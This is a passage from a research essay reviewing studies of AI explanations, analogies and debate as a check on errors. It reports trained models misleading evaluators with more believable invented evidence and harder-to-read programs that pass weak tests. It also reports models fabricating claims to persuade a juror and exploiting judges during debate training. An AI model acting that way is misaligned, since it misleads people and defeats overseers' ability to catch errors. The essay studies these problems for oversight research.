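In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes errors harder for people to catch. They used predicted human ratings to train a small language model that answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. They trained another small model to write computer programs that passed the two simplest of their tests, because people checking programs had mostly relied on simple tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned more when they were right.

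After training, people approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more correct. The next table shows how often people approved incorrect work.

| What the model was trained on | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward based on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
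| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its errors were easier to find.

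When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models' errors misled people far less often, so the original reward was probably the cause. The experiment had tight time limits, and its models are far weaker than those of 2026. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to spot.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models almost entirely for changing someone's mind. The model played the prosecutor in criminal cases from London's Old Bailey and tried to persuade a juror to convict, given a fixed list of evidence. When the juror was hard to persuade, training raised the number of fabricated claims from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also became worse at recognizing their own fabrications, so asking an AI system whether its explanation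 is accurate may be a weak check.

Because the juror was another AI model, this experiment doesn't show that people would have believed the fabrications. Logical arguments were also linked to larger changes of mind, so the reward favored some honest methods too. The best results came from combining instructions on fair persuasion with penalties for misleading tactics, sometimes after a little training on honest examples.

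Such penalties would be harder to apply to analogies. Wei and colleagues could check each claim against the list of evidence, but the thermostat comparison contains no false claim, so a check for fabrication would not flag it.

### What protected people from deceptive explanations

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied explanations that argue for the wrong answer. They asked 589 Americans to rate statements, including news headlines, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each statement true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their rating. Some participants saw only this label. Others also saw an explanation that the model GPT-3 had written by completing a sentence such as "This is false because".

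A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding an explanation shifted belief a further 0.3 and 0.7 points in the same directions. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. That comparison may exaggerate how persuasive the deceptive ones were, because someone who already believes a true headline can't raise their rating much when an honest explanation supports it.

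The researchers looked for traits that might protect people:

- People who did better on a test of resisting a tempting first answer were not clearly more resistant.
- People who said they knew more about a topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.
- Trust in AI made people more vulnerable to wrong labels, but it didn't measurably increase the extra effect of an explanation.

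Some explanations were invalid, meaning that the conclusion wouldn't follow even if the reasons given were true. People believed false headlines about 0.35 points less when the explanation supporting them was invalid. Validity made no clear difference for true headlines that the AI called false.

Danry and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to recognize invalid arguments. Such training might help an official who is told that the pump software is safe because thermostats are popular. The training would help less with an analogy that leaves something out, such as the comparison of reactors with meteors, which had no obvious error of logic but omitted most of the deaths an accident would cause.

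An incorrect explanation can also do harm when the advice is right. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, had 160 people identify the architectural styles of buildings with different kinds of AI support. People who got correct advice with incorrect explanations did worse when they later worked alone, apparently because they had learned the wrong way to tell the styles apart. Similarly, an official who approves a good project because of a bad analogy could misjudge the next project by applying the same analogy.

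### Feeling informed by an AI

For *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel recruited 128 people in August 2026 to look at charts showing why an AI had made a prediction, such as which facts raised a patient's estimated risk of death. Each person saw seven charts without an explanation and the same seven with one written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanations, people's agreement that they understood how the AI worked rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in its predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The rise in how well people felt they understood the AI statistically accounted for almost all of the rise in trust.

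Both figures measure perceptions. Nobody tested what participants understood or whether they could tell right predictions from wrong ones, which studies of appropriate reliance do test.

The instructions also told the model to present the chart as a decision-support tool and to include relevant improvements in accuracy, so one explanation mentioned that similar charts had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust a chart, but it doesn't help anyone understand how the AI reached its prediction.

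Each explanation had a section for an example or analogy. In one, the model compared a colored map of a circuit board to a pointer that directs an inspector to a suspicious area. Truss and colleagues didn't test this section separately, so the analogies may have caused much of the increase or none of it.

### AI-written analogies in the classroom

Teaching experiments have tested AI-written analogies more directly. Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, asked GPT-4o for three analogies for each of ten ideas from high school physics and biology. Sixteen of the 30 were correct. When they added rules against the errors they had found, the number correct was still 16. When the model chose the analogy it rated best for each idea, six of its ten choices were correct.

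Picking at random would have given about five correct analogies. If the errors had been spread evenly over the ten ideas, about nine would have had at least one correct analogy to choose from. The errors may have clustered, since all five biology choices were correct and three of the five physics choices were wrong. Even so, asking a model for its best analogy was a poor safeguard in 2024 or 2025. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but Shao's team hasn't repeated the count with them.

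The researchers then gave 20 questions to students at a Chinese high school. Twenty-two students had textbook explanations, and 22 had the same explanations with AI-written analogies. The analogies raised scores in biology but not clearly in physics. They raised confidence in both subjects. Students' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

One correct analogy led some students to a wrong answer. In the immune system, B cells recognize an invader, and plasma cells release antibodies to destroy it. The analogy described the release of antibodies but left out the recognition, and some students concluded that plasma cells do both. Students with the analogy scored 27 percentage points lower on that question than students without it. The missing fact was in the textbook passage on the same sheet, but two of the four students interviewed from the analogy group said they had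 read the analogies first and didn't return to the textbook if the answer seemed clear.

This is the closest evidence that an AI-written analogy can hide a fact someone needs, even when the full explanation is available. But it comes from one question, and chance could have contributed to the result. In a later part of the study, teachers chose and edited the analogies before using them in class, with encouraging results. The physics teacher advised using an analogy for only part of an idea, such as comparing a nuclear chain reaction to falling dominoes, because forcing a counterpart for every feature produces errors.

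Two smaller studies found little benefit in test scores. In *LLM-Generated Personalized Analogies to Foster AI Literacy in Adult Novices*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) taught 60 adults about two AI methods. Half got analogies that GPT-4 had tailored to their interests, and half got standard material, which also contained some analogies. Scores on a multiple-choice quiz rose by 2.56 points with the tailored analogies and 2.64 without them, yet the group with tailored analogies felt they had learned faster and were more confident they could explain the ideas. Experts graded that group's written answers higher for understanding and applying the ideas, but slightly lower for accuracy. The paper reports some of its statistics confusingly, so small differences deserve little weight.

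Cristescu (2025), in *Conceptual Bridges in Machine Learning*, asked 15 people with some training in the field, mostly undergraduates, to rate GPT-4o's analogies for parts of a neural network. The raters' agreement was 0.119, about as low as among the experts who rated the beak and lemon analogies. The best-rated analogies then produced no significant gain among 23 beginners, though a real gain could easily go undetected in so small a group. If trained people can't agree on which analogies are good, a developer will have trouble rewarding a model for writing good ones, and may instead reward it for writing ones that readers like.

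### An opposing AI

An overseer who can't find the flaw in an explanation might ask a second AI system to look for it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version of this, called debate, in 2018. Two AI systems of equal ability defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person or a weaker AI decides which answer is right. The proposal relies on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

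*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) reported an encouraging early result with debaters who could read a text that the judge couldn't see. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate helped both human judges and weaker AI judges in Khan's study, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. Wen's evaluators heard only one side, and they made more mistakes when the model was more convincing.

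In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared debate with a single AI adviser. They asked 68 people to judge claims about covid-19, including claims about how well cloth masks work. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued over a claim for three rounds. In others, one copy argued for an answer that was as likely to be wrong as right. Judges could ask questions in both kinds of session.

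Carro and colleagues used a similar comparison with 507 people, some of whom also judged in groups. The topics were less familiar, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the arguments. The researchers chose participants so that about half in each group started with a false belief about the topic. The table shows how often individual judges were right in the two studies.

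| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Covid claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Covid claims, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the covid study, a single adviser could often mislead judges. Judges who began with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Those who began with the wrong answer switched 74.7% of the time when the adviser was right. So the judges could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but not reliably.

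Debate also improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score,

B = (1/N) Σ(f − o)²

where N is the number of judgments, f is a person's confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. With one adviser, they would have been better calibrated if they had claimed to know nothing, and with a debate they did only slightly better than that.

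The gain in Carro's study looks larger but calls for more caution. Judges reached only 57.6% after a debate, when guessing would have given 50%. They started lower than the people with one adviser, which left them more room to improve. The percentages imply about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the one-adviser group, too few to rule out that chance explains the nine-point gap between their final scores. The debate group's improvement from its starting point was statistically significant. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, without experts to check them.

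Of the judges who rated their confidence after a debate at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right, compared with 61% overall. Combining several people's votes, with more weight given to confident people, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, unlike in Xie's experiment on emissions, probably because answers about history or policy are harder to prove.

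Debate helps AI judges less reliably. In Carro's study, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, but the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also describe two 2026 studies that used debate to train models. In one, the models exploited flaws in their reward less often than models given ordinary training with AI feedback. In the other, models became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

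### Attacking an analogy

None of these experiments isolated analogies. The debaters could use any argument, and no group saw the same analogy with and without an opponent's criticism. The closest result still comes from the critique in Slovic's mock trial about asbestos, but a person wrote that critique, and its target was a comparison in a table of numbers.

An opponent could respond to the thermostat analogy by pointing out that a failed thermostat leaves one house cold, while a failed sensor could leave a whole city without water. Or it could offer a rival analogy, such as an airliner with a single engine. The official would then have two vivid comparisons and, like people who read about Coke and Ford in the Microsoft case, might choose the one that suited her existing opinion. Pointing out the difference is more useful because she can check it by asking an engineer how many sensors there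 are.

The opponent would also have to be good at finding what the analogy left out. In the invented example, choosing from five analogies raised the chance of a hidden risk from 30% to 83%. An opponent would have to expose the risk in about 64% of those cases to bring the chance back to 30%. Debates often use two copies of the same model, so if the first copy fails to detect a risk, the second will probably fail to detect it too.
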